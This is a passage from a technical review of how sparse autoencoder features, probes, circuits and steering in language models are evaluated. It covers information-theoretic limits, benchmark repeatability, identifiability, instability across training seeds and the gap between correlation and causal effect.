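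Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, describe how a network trained to maximize such an estimate can fail to represent some of the objects in a video. Once it represents a few of them, it can already distinguish the true next frame from a randomly chosen one. The estimate can then hardly rise any further, so further training does little to make the network represent the rest. An explanation could likewise reach the highest measurable score while leaving out much of what it should contain.

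The limit doesn't matter when the output has little entropy. A yes-or-no answer has at most 1 bit, and a language model's choice of the next token from a vocabulary of 50,000 has at most 15.6 bits. In such cases, one can estimate completeness safely by training a predictor of the output on some of the explanations and measuring its average loss, in bits, on the others. On average, this loss can't be lower than H(Y|E), so H(Y) minus the loss is a cautious estimate of I(E;Y). By a standard bound that McAllester and Stratos cite, if the loss on any single input is at most 5 bits, the average over 10,000 inputs is within 0.07 bits of its true value with 95% confidence.

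Showing that an explanation carries any information at all also takes fewer samples. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, worked out how many are necessary to tell a mutual information of zero from one of at least ε, when both variables have a limited number of values. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number is the smaller of

a^(3/4) b^(1/4) / ε and a^(2/3) b^(1/3) / ε^(4/3)

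where a and b are the numbers of values and a is the larger. If an explanation has ten times as many possible values, the test therefore needs at most about 5.6 times as many samples. Again, this doesn't help with free text, which has practically unlimited possible values.

### What a probe can extract

A predictor's loss measures something different from mutual information, because it depends on what the predictor can learn. InfoE, which allows only linear predictors, is based on a theory of usable information that Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020. For any chosen family V of predictors, the usable information is

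I_V(E→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|E)

The two terms are the lowest average losses that a member of V can reach without E and with E. If V contains every possible predictor, the score is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can raise the score, as when undoing the xor in the masked representation raised InfoE from 0.5 to 1. A later layer of a network can therefore score higher than an earlier one without containing more information, because the network has put the information into a form the probe can use.

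A usable-information score is therefore incomplete without the name of the predictor, because changing the predictor can change how the models rank, as it did with the teapot images. The ranking also changed when Hsu and colleagues used pictures of a robot arm. With a linear predictor, a plain autoencoder scored higher than their own model (0.72 against 0.63), but with a random forest it scored slightly lower (0.83 against 0.85).

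Across all the models and datasets tested, the rank correlation between matching InfoMEC and DCI scores was 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness.

A probe can also seem to find information that isn't there if researchers test it on its training data. Hsu and colleagues do this for InfoE, which is harmless because they have at most 18 codes and 10,000 samples. But if the codes were 4,096 SAE features, all unrelated to the factor, a linear model fitted to 10,000 samples would explain about 41% of the factor's variance in those samples. Testing the probe on new data fixes this, but an overly flexible probe then tends to score too low because it has learned chance patterns in the training data.

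For a yes/no output, a probe tested on enough new data can't seriously overstate the information, so a good result is evidence that the explanation is sufficient. A bad result, such as a low InfoE, may only mean that the information is hard to extract. A probe also can't establish that information is absent, for example that an explanation doesn't leak the answer or that the part of the activations an SAE fails to reconstruct contains nothing important, because that requires an upper limit on the information, which a probe can't provide.

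### How repeatable are today's feature scores?

Researchers usually use SAEBench, a standard set of tests, to compare SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six of these tests. None is a mutual information score, but the results show how repeatable current scores for language-model features are.

- **Sparse probing** trains a probe on a few features to predict a property of a text, such as its language. A newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and chooses the probe's settings more carefully.
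- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a deliberately biased probe, for example one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears after switching off the features most related to gender.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a separate probe for each of several classes, such as professions. It then switches off the features most important to one probe and checks whether that probe suffers more than the others.
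- **Autointerp** has one language model describe a feature and another predict from the description when the feature will be active.
- **RAVEL** uses features to change one attribute that the model predicts for an entity, and checks that related entities stay the same.

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same 65,000-feature SAE for Google's language model Gemma 2. Only the random seed changed, so any difference between runs is noise. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95% level.

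| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, causal effect | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 features, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. The best tests are precise enough for most comparisons.

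Chanin then trained new SAEs and tested them repeatedly during training. With 500 features switched off, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. SCR fell on two of four SAEs even at its usual setting of 10 features.

The tests agreed more when the SAEs differed more. On four SAEs with two designs and two levels of sparsity, the average rank correlation between tests was 0.44. On four versions of a single design that differed in only one setting, it was 0.08, practically no agreement. These figures are rough because each group had only four kinds of SAE, but the second group resembles the comparisons researchers usually make when they propose an improvement.

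Chanin trained each of the four similar versions three times and checked which of 34 measures could distinguish them with confidence. Only seven could, and four of those measure only how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations. On several of the others, including RAVEL's causal effect and sparse probing with one feature, each round of training produced a different winner, so a researcher who trained each version only once would have reported a winner that was mostly luck.

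Because a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, Chanin also created artificial activations from 16,384 known features, trained 35 SAEs on them, and added an ideal SAE built from the true features. At SCR's usual setting, the ideal SAE scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. With 500 features switched off, the rank correlation between SCR scores and how well the SAEs had recovered the true features was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower.

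Sparse probing did much better. For properties that involved features the SAEs could represent, its correlations were between 0.48 and 0.87 in nearly every setting. But its accuracy was close to the maximum even when an SAE's features were imperfect. With 16 features, it detected a single true feature with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, while the same SAEs scored only between 0.56 and 0.79 on a scale where 1 means that an SAE's features match the true ones exactly.

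## Can a score tell which of several explanations is right?

Two different explanations may have exactly the same true score. More data and better estimators make the estimate of that score more precise, but they can't make the score favor either explanation. Whether anything else in the data favors one is a question of identifiability. Factors are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible answer, apart from differences we agree to ignore.

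Joshi and colleagues define this formally. The factors z produce an input x = g(z), and an encoder f turns the input into codes. The encoder identifies the factors if

f(g(z)) = h(z)

where h is one of the changes we agree to ignore. The table gives the usual choices for an electrical circuit whose factors are temperature (T) and voltage (V).

| Changes we ignore | Codes that would still count |
| --- | --- |
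| Reordering and rescaling | 3V, −2T |
| Reordering and an invertible transformation of each factor | V³, tanh T |
| Any invertible linear transformation | T + V, T − V |

A linear model can use linearly mixed codes just as well as the originals, but a person who reads one code at a time will find them harder to interpret. Sufficiency is the same in every row because all these changes are invertible.

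### Rotating two factors

Take two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, that each follow the standard bell curve (a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two codes:

c₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and c₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Rotating z₁ and z₂ gives new codes that are also independent standard Gaussians, because the joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change. Each pair determines the other, so both predict the data, and any model's output, equally well.

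The codes still mean different things. Each new code has a correlation of 1/√2 in size with each old factor, and for Gaussians this gives

I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) = −½ log₂ ½ = ½ bit

By comparison, a code equal to z₁ would share infinitely many bits with it, because it would determine z₁ exactly. MIG detects the rotation because both codes share half a bit with each factor, which makes the gap 0. But computing MIG requires the true values of z₁ and z₂. If someone supplied c₁ and c₂ as the true factors instead, the rotated codes would score perfectly and the unrotated codes would score 0.

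The earlier codes S + C and S − C, which mix two fair bits, are easier to detect because they depend on each other. If S + C is 1, then S − C must be 1 or −1, and otherwise it is 0. A search for independent codes would reject the mixed codes. Linear independent component analysis (ICA), a standard method for separating mixed signals, relies on this kind of dependence and therefore assumes that the factors aren't Gaussian.

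### The impossibility theorem

If factors can be mixed nonlinearly, the mixing can be impossible to detect from their distribution, whatever that distribution is. Locatello and colleagues prove that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged but make every new factor depend on every old one almost everywhere.

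The proof constructs such a transformation. Suppose, for example, that the factors are an object's size and brightness, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that one object has size 0.9 and brightness 0.5.

1. Replace each factor with its percentile. Here the values are already percentiles, so they stay at 0.9 and 0.5.
2. Replace each percentile with the value of a standard Gaussian at that percentile. This gives 1.28 and 0.
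3. Rotate the result with any matrix that has no zero entries. A rotation by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and 0.91.
4. Undo the second step and then the first. The new factors are 0.82 and 0.82.

If the object shrinks to size 0.5 and its brightness stays the same, both new factors fall to 0.5. Yet across all objects, the new factors are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, like size and brightness.

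For any process that generates images from size and brightness, a second process could start from the new factors, undo the transformation and generate the same images with the same frequencies. A method given only the images cannot determine which process produced them. If its codes match the factors of one process, they are entangled with the factors of the other.

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had reached similar results for nonlinear ICA in 1999. Locatello and colleagues credit them, and say the main novelty in their own work is that they explicitly construct factors that are completely entangled with the originals.

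The theorem concerns arbitrary processes, but real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. Success then depends on whether the method's built-in preferences match the data. In the experiments with thousands of autoencoders, those preferences often only partly determined the result. The training method and its main setting together explained between 29% and 89% of the variation in MIG, depending on the dataset. The rest was due to chance, since the models otherwise differed only in their random seeds. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

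### What restores identifiability

Extra knowledge about how the data arose can rule out the wrong answers. Joshi and colleagues list several kinds for which researchers have proved identifiability, and the two Gaussian factors show how they work. (The published theorems also cover nonlinear mixing, under stricter conditions.)

An auxiliary variable is something we observe alongside the data, such as the hour someone took a photo. Suppose z₁ has a variance of 4 at night and 1 by day, while z₂ always has a variance of 1. At night the rotated codes have a correlation of 0.6, but the original factors are independent at every hour. Requiring independence at every hour therefore excludes the rotation.

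Temporal structure helps in a similar way. If z₁ has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value in the next video frame, and z₂ only 0.1, then c₁ has a correlation of 0.4 with the next frame's c₂, whereas the original factors never predict each other. If both factors persisted equally, this correlation would be 0 and nobody could detect the rotation.

Paired data gives two versions of an input that differ in only one factor. Raising z₁ by 1 changes one of the original codes but both of the rotated ones, so a method that minimizes the number of changes will select the originals. Sparse mechanisms extend this idea to causes. If each action or factor directly affects only a few others, codes in which everything affects everything else are probably mixtures.

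In each case, the assumption determines which explanation the method returns. If someone built the pairs by changing c₁ and holding c₂ fixed, the same method would return the rotated codes, and they would score equally well.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* tested paired data on language models. It used sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and made pairs of these concepts increasingly correlated in the training data. One type of SAE learns from the differences between two sentences' activations, and its features are provably identifiable. Its match with the known concepts stayed steady even at extreme correlations, whereas other methods began to degrade above about 0.5. Supervised probes still matched the concepts much better in most conditions, so labels are the better choice when the concepts of interest are already known.

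### What perfect DCI-ES scores would establish

Eastwood and colleagues connect their scores to identifiability. Besides disentanglement (D), compactness (C) and informativeness (I), they define explicitness (E), which measures how complex a predictor must be to extract the factors. They train predictors of increasing complexity and plot the error of each. If the simplest predictor reaches the lowest error, E is 1.

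Starting from a linear predictor, perfect scores would establish the following:

| Scores equal to 1 | The codes match the factors, apart from |
| --- | --- |
| I and E | an invertible linear transformation |
| D, C and I | reordering and an invertible transformation of each factor |
| D, C, I and E | reordering and changes of sign |

For the rotated Gaussian codes, I and E are 1 while D and C are 0, so the table gives the correct diagnosis, a linear mixture.

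The results involving D and C require equal numbers of codes and factors, and a measure of importance that is zero only if the predictor ignores the code. Without the second condition, the claim would be false. For example, the masked representation has perfect D and C scores when importance is measured by mutual information, and a perfect I score with a flexible predictor, but its second code isn't color. Mutual information doesn't detect the predictor's use of that code. Eastwood and colleagues warn that measures based on average performance can fail similarly, because a code may help on some inputs and hurt on others.

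When *From Isolation to Entanglement* applied these scores to SAEs for language models, D, I and E were high and C was low. Each feature mostly followed one concept, but a probe generally needed about ten features to do as well as it could on a single concept. The paper concludes that the SAEs identify the concepts up to a linear transformation. But an SAE has thousands of features and there were only four concepts, so the representation can't be an invertible transformation of them. The high scores show that simple probes can read the four concepts from the features, which is useful but doesn't establish what the remaining features mean. High scores also didn't guarantee that steering one feature would leave other concepts unchanged.

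Even flawless scores would depend on the chosen list of factors. The teapot images described earlier have red, green and blue as their three color factors. A representation that stored hue, saturation and brightness would lose points, although it would be perfect if those had been the listed factors. Joshi and colleagues accept both the full list of four factors for their electrical circuit and a shorter list of temperature and current, and the right choice depends on the task.

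### Language models and random seeds

Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that trained language models don't come with a list of true factors, so we can't check directly that each feature matches one concept.

Researchers can check whether a method gives the same answer when they run it again. If the data and assumptions determine the features, two successful training runs should find the same ones.

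Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on identical data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted two matched features as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs trained on the small language model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

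Many of the unshared features were not obviously meaningless. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. Its closest counterpart in the other SAE was almost unrelated. Someone who saw only that other SAE would have no reason to suspect that the feature was missing.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to study the features that disappear from one run to the next. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Switching off a given number of stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones.

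Their explanation is essentially the rotation problem. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but as a group they spanned much the same region of activation space in every run. The team reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. Each run found the plane but used different axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

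More training didn't remove the problem, as the unstable share leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In a control on a GPT-2 with random weights, descriptions of the model's SAE features could still score well on automated tests, but hardly any of the features were stable.

Stability also varies with the SAE's settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that three runs on a small model shared about 64% of features when 64 could be active at once, but only 3% when 256 could be. They also predicted which features would recur, using six easily computed statistics from a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the predictor ranked them correctly 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lay to its neighbors', and features in crowded regions were more stable,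 contrary to what the team had expected. These statistics can flag doubtful features without more runs. But the runs in all three studies used the data in the same order, so they probably agree more than fully independent runs would.

### The case for requiring consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should treat consistency across runs as an essential test of an SAE. Otherwise they have to reinterpret the features after every training run, and can't tell a property of the model from an accident of initialization. Their proposed score pairs the features of two SAEs and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features active, scored about 0.80 on Pythia-160M, far above the roughly 0.15 expected from random directions in a space of that size. But 0.80 is close to a best case, because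 the team chose the settings that gave the highest consistency. The score also varied with how often features were active, from an average of 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most frequent.

They also give a theoretical reason to hope that the features can be identified. If each activation is a combination of at most k features, the reconstruction is perfect, and no two different combinations produce the same activation, then enough suitable examples determine the features up to reordering and rescaling. Sparsity is the extra assumption here, much as temporal structure was for the Gaussian factors.

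If k of n features are active at a time, the theorem guarantees that k × C(n, k)² examples are enough, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. In Song and colleagues' toy experiment, with 16 features and three active at a time, this comes to about 940,000, though 50,000 examples were enough for nearly perfect recovery. For an SAE with 16,384 features and 64 active, it is about 10³⁶³. Fewer may well be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, and real SAEs also don't reconstruct perfectly.

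The studies disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues favor TopK SAEs over the older design, which penalizes the total activation. Paulo and Belrose find the older design more stable, as do Gerasimov and colleagues. The studies use different training settings and different measures. Song and colleagues average the similarity over all features, while the others count features above a threshold. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the older design had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity.

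Consistency is also a weaker property than correctness. Principal component analysis returns the same directions each time it runs on the same data, whether or not the model uses those directions. Circuits can also be consistent without being specific to a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components recur across examples of a task, but that circuits for different tasks consist largely of the same components. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task but didn't recur reliably.

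### Several circuits for one behavior

A mechanistic explanation includes both a network's features and how the network combines them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one such explanation can meet the field's criteria. They trained a network to compute the XOR of two bits. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to check every possible circuit.

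Eighty-five circuits each reproduced the network's behavior perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations, meaning ways to assign logic gates to its neurons that were consistent with their activations. The median number of explanations per network rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one explanation.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One algorithm for xor checks that at least one bit is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first bit is 1, then whether only the second is, and accepts either case. Their intermediate steps differ, so they are different explanations of how a network works. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both in the same network, even though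 their test replaced internal values and checked that the algorithm and the network responded alike. A score based only on the output is 1 for all these explanations.

Such networks are tiny, and training one on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the same problem in five Pythia models, using a task where the model must copy the token that followed the same sequence earlier. They extracted 75 circuits, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, but each worked about as well on other kinds of tokens as on the kind used to extract it. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The team concludes that the search method draws from a family of interchangeable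 circuits, so finding different connections is not enough to show that the mechanisms differ.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes this reading. Mahale ran thousands of analyses of one GPT-2 behavior with settings taken from published software, and turned each circuit into a standard statement for the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires. The statements differed in 73% of pairs of analyses. The most common statement placed the behavior mainly in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. Pairs of circuits also disagreed functionally about 40% of the time, hardly better than chance.

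The two results are compatible. Makou and colleagues used one search method, whereas Mahale varied the method, the way of switching components off and the measure of success. Two circuits that each matched the model on 90% of inputs could disagree on at most 20% of them, so many of Mahale's circuits probably didn't reproduce the model well. Mahale's study is therefore better evidence that common settings produce poor circuits than that many good explanations coexist. It covers only one model and one task. The disagreement fell to 27% when Mahale held the circuit's size fixed and ignored it in the statement.

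*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a clearer case of coexisting explanations in three language models with one to two billion parameters. The models answered questions that needed two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba, then from Simba to Scar. Overwriting 12 selected neurons with their values from the first step alone often made the intermediate answer, Simba, the model's preferred answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where overwriting the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened more often when the model was less confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results.

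### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Many researchers are untroubled by this. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating SAE features as a useful way to divide up activation space, without assuming they are the features the model truly uses. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar position, that an explanation is good if it lets us predict or control the model. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics are a precedent in physics, since they start from different quantities and make identical predictions.

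Song and colleagues reply that a useful decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable, and that anyone making claims about causes or safety needs to measure that stability. I think both sides are right, but about different claims. Either pair of Gaussian codes can be used to predict a classifier's answers, but the claim that the classifier has a separate code for size is true of only one pair.

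A cautious researcher can limit claims to what all well-fitting explanations share, such as the plane that appeared in every run of Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, or the core connections in Makou and colleagues' circuits. Claims that a feature is absent are harder to defend. If a team finds no deception-related feature in one SAE, a second SAE trained with a different seed might contain one. For example, only one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a feature for country names in Supreme Court citations.

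## Does a high score predict what happens when a feature is changed?

Controlling a model through its features requires knowing what the model will do when someone changes one. In an intervention, researchers set a feature, or part of the input, to a chosen value and observe the effect. A score in bits measures only association, and a feature can be perfectly associated with the model's behavior even when intervening on it has no effect.

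Suppose a sentiment model reads only the words of a film review, not its star rating, and answers no exactly when the review contains a complaint. If, in the test data, every review with a complaint has one star and every other review has five, the rating predicts the answer perfectly, so its normalized score as an explanation of the output is 1. But changing a review's rating from one star to five while keeping its words the same doesn't change the answer.

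In the notation of causal inference, do(B = b) means that someone sets B to b instead of just observing it. If the model answers no on half of the reviews, then

P(no | B = one star) = 1, but P(no | do(B = one star)) = ½

The score depends only on the first kind of probability. More test data of the same kind wouldn't help, because A and B always occur together in it. The same can happen inside a network if an SAE feature tracks B and no later layer uses that feature.

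A low score also doesn't mean that changing a feature will have little effect. For example, one of two independent fair bits gives no information about their xor, but flipping that bit always flips the xor.

### Information that is present but unused

Researchers studying probes found this problem years ago. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence implies another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes could still tell past from present in other sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes did about as well on models trained on the same amount of data without this restriction.

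Much of this information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. When one model started with random vectors instead, its probe accuracy fell from 82% to 61%. The control was imperfect because the automatic rule for detecting tense agreed with the original labels only 89% of the time, but a few stray sentences probably can't explain such similar results.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went further and removed the information. They trained a linear probe for a property on the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from context, and deleted the directions the probe used. They repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing, then had BERT predict words from what was left. Its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

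| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 32% | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 86% | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 59% | 85% | 94% | 94% |

A probe could easily find where phrases start, but deleting that information did not damage the model. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from deletion, although six properties are too few to establish much. The last column is an essential control because deleting enough directions of any kind damages a model.

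Whether a model uses a feature also depends on the task. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, as it was trained to do, removing information about where phrases end from its representations lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

### High disentanglement, unselective steering

Probes read information from a whole layer. SAEs are supposed to do better by giving each concept its own features, which people could then adjust one at a time. *From Isolation to Entanglement* tested this on data where every concept was known. A grammar generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present,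 positive and science.

The team compared several kinds of SAE on the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs had scored high on disentanglement but low on compactness, so the team expected steering to be selective. If steering failed, they thought it would probably be because a single feature holds only part of a concept, so changing it would have a weak effect on the target.

For each value, such as positive sentiment, they took the feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that only the steering could change the result. Probes on the model's last layer then measured how much the log-odds of every value changed. (Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is a probability.)

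Let Δ(i→j) be the size of the change in value j when someone steers the top feature for value i. The paper defines two ratios:

selectivity = Δ(i→i) / Σⱼ Δ(i→j)

independence = Δ(i→i) / Σⱼ Δ(j→i)

The sums cover only values of other concepts, so for positive sentiment they leave out neutral and negative sentiment. Selectivity is high if the feature moves its own target far more than it moves the values of other concepts. Independence is high if the target responds to its own feature far more than to the features for other concepts. Both ratios can exceed 1 because the sums leave out the target. A selectivity of 1 means the target moves as much as all the values of other concepts combined.

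The team also varied how strongly positive sentiment went together with science in the SAEs' training data. These are the average ratios:

| Type of SAE | Correlation in the training data | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
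| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Trained on differences | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Steering raised the target, but it also moved many unrelated values. At a selectivity of 0.25, the unrelated values together moved four times as much as the target. Each concept has seven to nine unrelated values, so each value moved about half as much as the target on average. A feature that moved everything equally would have a selectivity between 0.11 and 0.14.

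Some individual results were much better, reaching 1.67 for independence and 1.29 for selectivity. The SAE trained on differences between sentences has provably identifiable features, but on average it was no more selective than the others.

Before steering, the last-layer probes were at chance on the concepts they weren't trained for, so the team attributes the spillover to the features and not to the probes. That is probably mostly right, but steering to five times a feature's maximum takes it far outside its normal range, and some of the spillover may come from pushing the model into states it never reaches without steering.

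The sentences came from a synthetic grammar, which is much narrower than ordinary text, and the team tested only four concepts, all categorical. They describe the experiment as a way to study when steering can fail, not how often it fails in practice. In one respect, these limits make the result more worrying, because a small set of perfectly labeled concepts should be an easy case.

### Why additive effects can still be unselective

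The team then steered two features at once and compared the joint effect with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for both values tested (science and positive sentiment). The features hardly interacted, but this may not mean that they control separate things.

Accurately predicting the combined effect of steering several features doesn't show that each feature affects only one concept. Suppose steering one feature raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and of science by 1, and steering another raises them by 1 and 3. If the effects add, steering both raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 3 and of science by 4. This prediction is exact even though each feature affects both concepts. In matrix form, steering with strengths a changes the log-odds by Ma. These effects are additive for any matrix M, but they are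 selective only if M's off-diagonal entries are close to zero.

Additivity is still useful. If the effects also grow in proportion to the steering strength, adding three units of the first feature and subtracting one unit of the second would raise positive sentiment by 5 and leave science unchanged. Finding that combination requires measuring the effects first, and concepts that no one measured may still change.

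### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

Nearly all the SAEs in that experiment had high disentanglement scores, so the experiment can't show whether a higher score goes with better steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar relationship on a larger scale, though their score wasn't in bits. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity.

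They measured interpretability with Autointerp, the SAEBench test based on descriptions of features. They measured steering with AxBench, in which a language model rates the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept, follows the instructions and reads fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so in a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and absent or slightly negative among those with 520 or more active features.

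Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words. Average steering scores rose from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, which is still low on a scale with a maximum of 2. They report that interpretability no longer correlated with utility after this selection (τ = −0.07).

That conclusion goes too far. The second correlation is between interpretability and each SAE's percentage gain from selection, not its final steering score, so it shows only that interpretability doesn't predict how much selection helps. If selection improved every SAE by the same percentage, interpretability would have no correlation with the gain, but the ranking of the SAEs and the original τ of 0.30 would not change.

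### Changing one thing in a picture

Researchers can also intervene by changing the input and observing the features. The interventional robustness score, one of the disentanglement metrics discussed earlier, is based on this approach. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (2018) introduced the score and showed how to estimate it from observational data.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made the changes directly, using an image generator to produce pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In one set, a bird's breast might change from solid to spotted while its pose and background stay the same. In the other, an object such as an umbrella disappears from a busy scene. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

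Their first score measures association, using up to three SAE features that together fire on the pictures with a given attribute and on few others. The second measures whether those features respond to the edit, switching on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears. A feature that detects water might match "webbed feet" well in ordinary photographs, but it wouldn't react if only the feet changed.

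On the birds, SAEs with better matches also tended to respond better to the edits. On the busy scenes, the correlation was near zero for groups of features and negative for single features. Larger dictionaries were part of the reason. For TopK SAEs trained on birds, the matching score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary is more likely to produce a good match by accident, but Klotz and colleagues had already subtracted the score of an untrained SAE to correct for this.

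The response score was close to zero for untrained SAEs and random activations, as it should be. But it relies on good annotations and tests only whether a feature detects an attribute. A feature could score well without affecting what the model does next. Klotz and colleagues leave experiments that change the features to future work.

### Choosing features by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that many failures come from choosing the wrong features. Researchers usually pick a feature because of the text that activates it, but detecting a concept and producing it are different jobs. Arad and colleagues measure them separately:

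- The **input score** is the share of the words that most activate a feature that also appear among the 20 words its direction most favors in the model's vocabulary.
- The **output score** measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability and rank of those favored words after a neutral prompt.

Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Input features were mostly in the first half of the network and output features in the last third. One input feature in Gemma 2 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was practically zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

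Keeping only features with high output scores improved steering on AxBench:

| Method, on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE, as AxBench first reported | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues without filtering | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |

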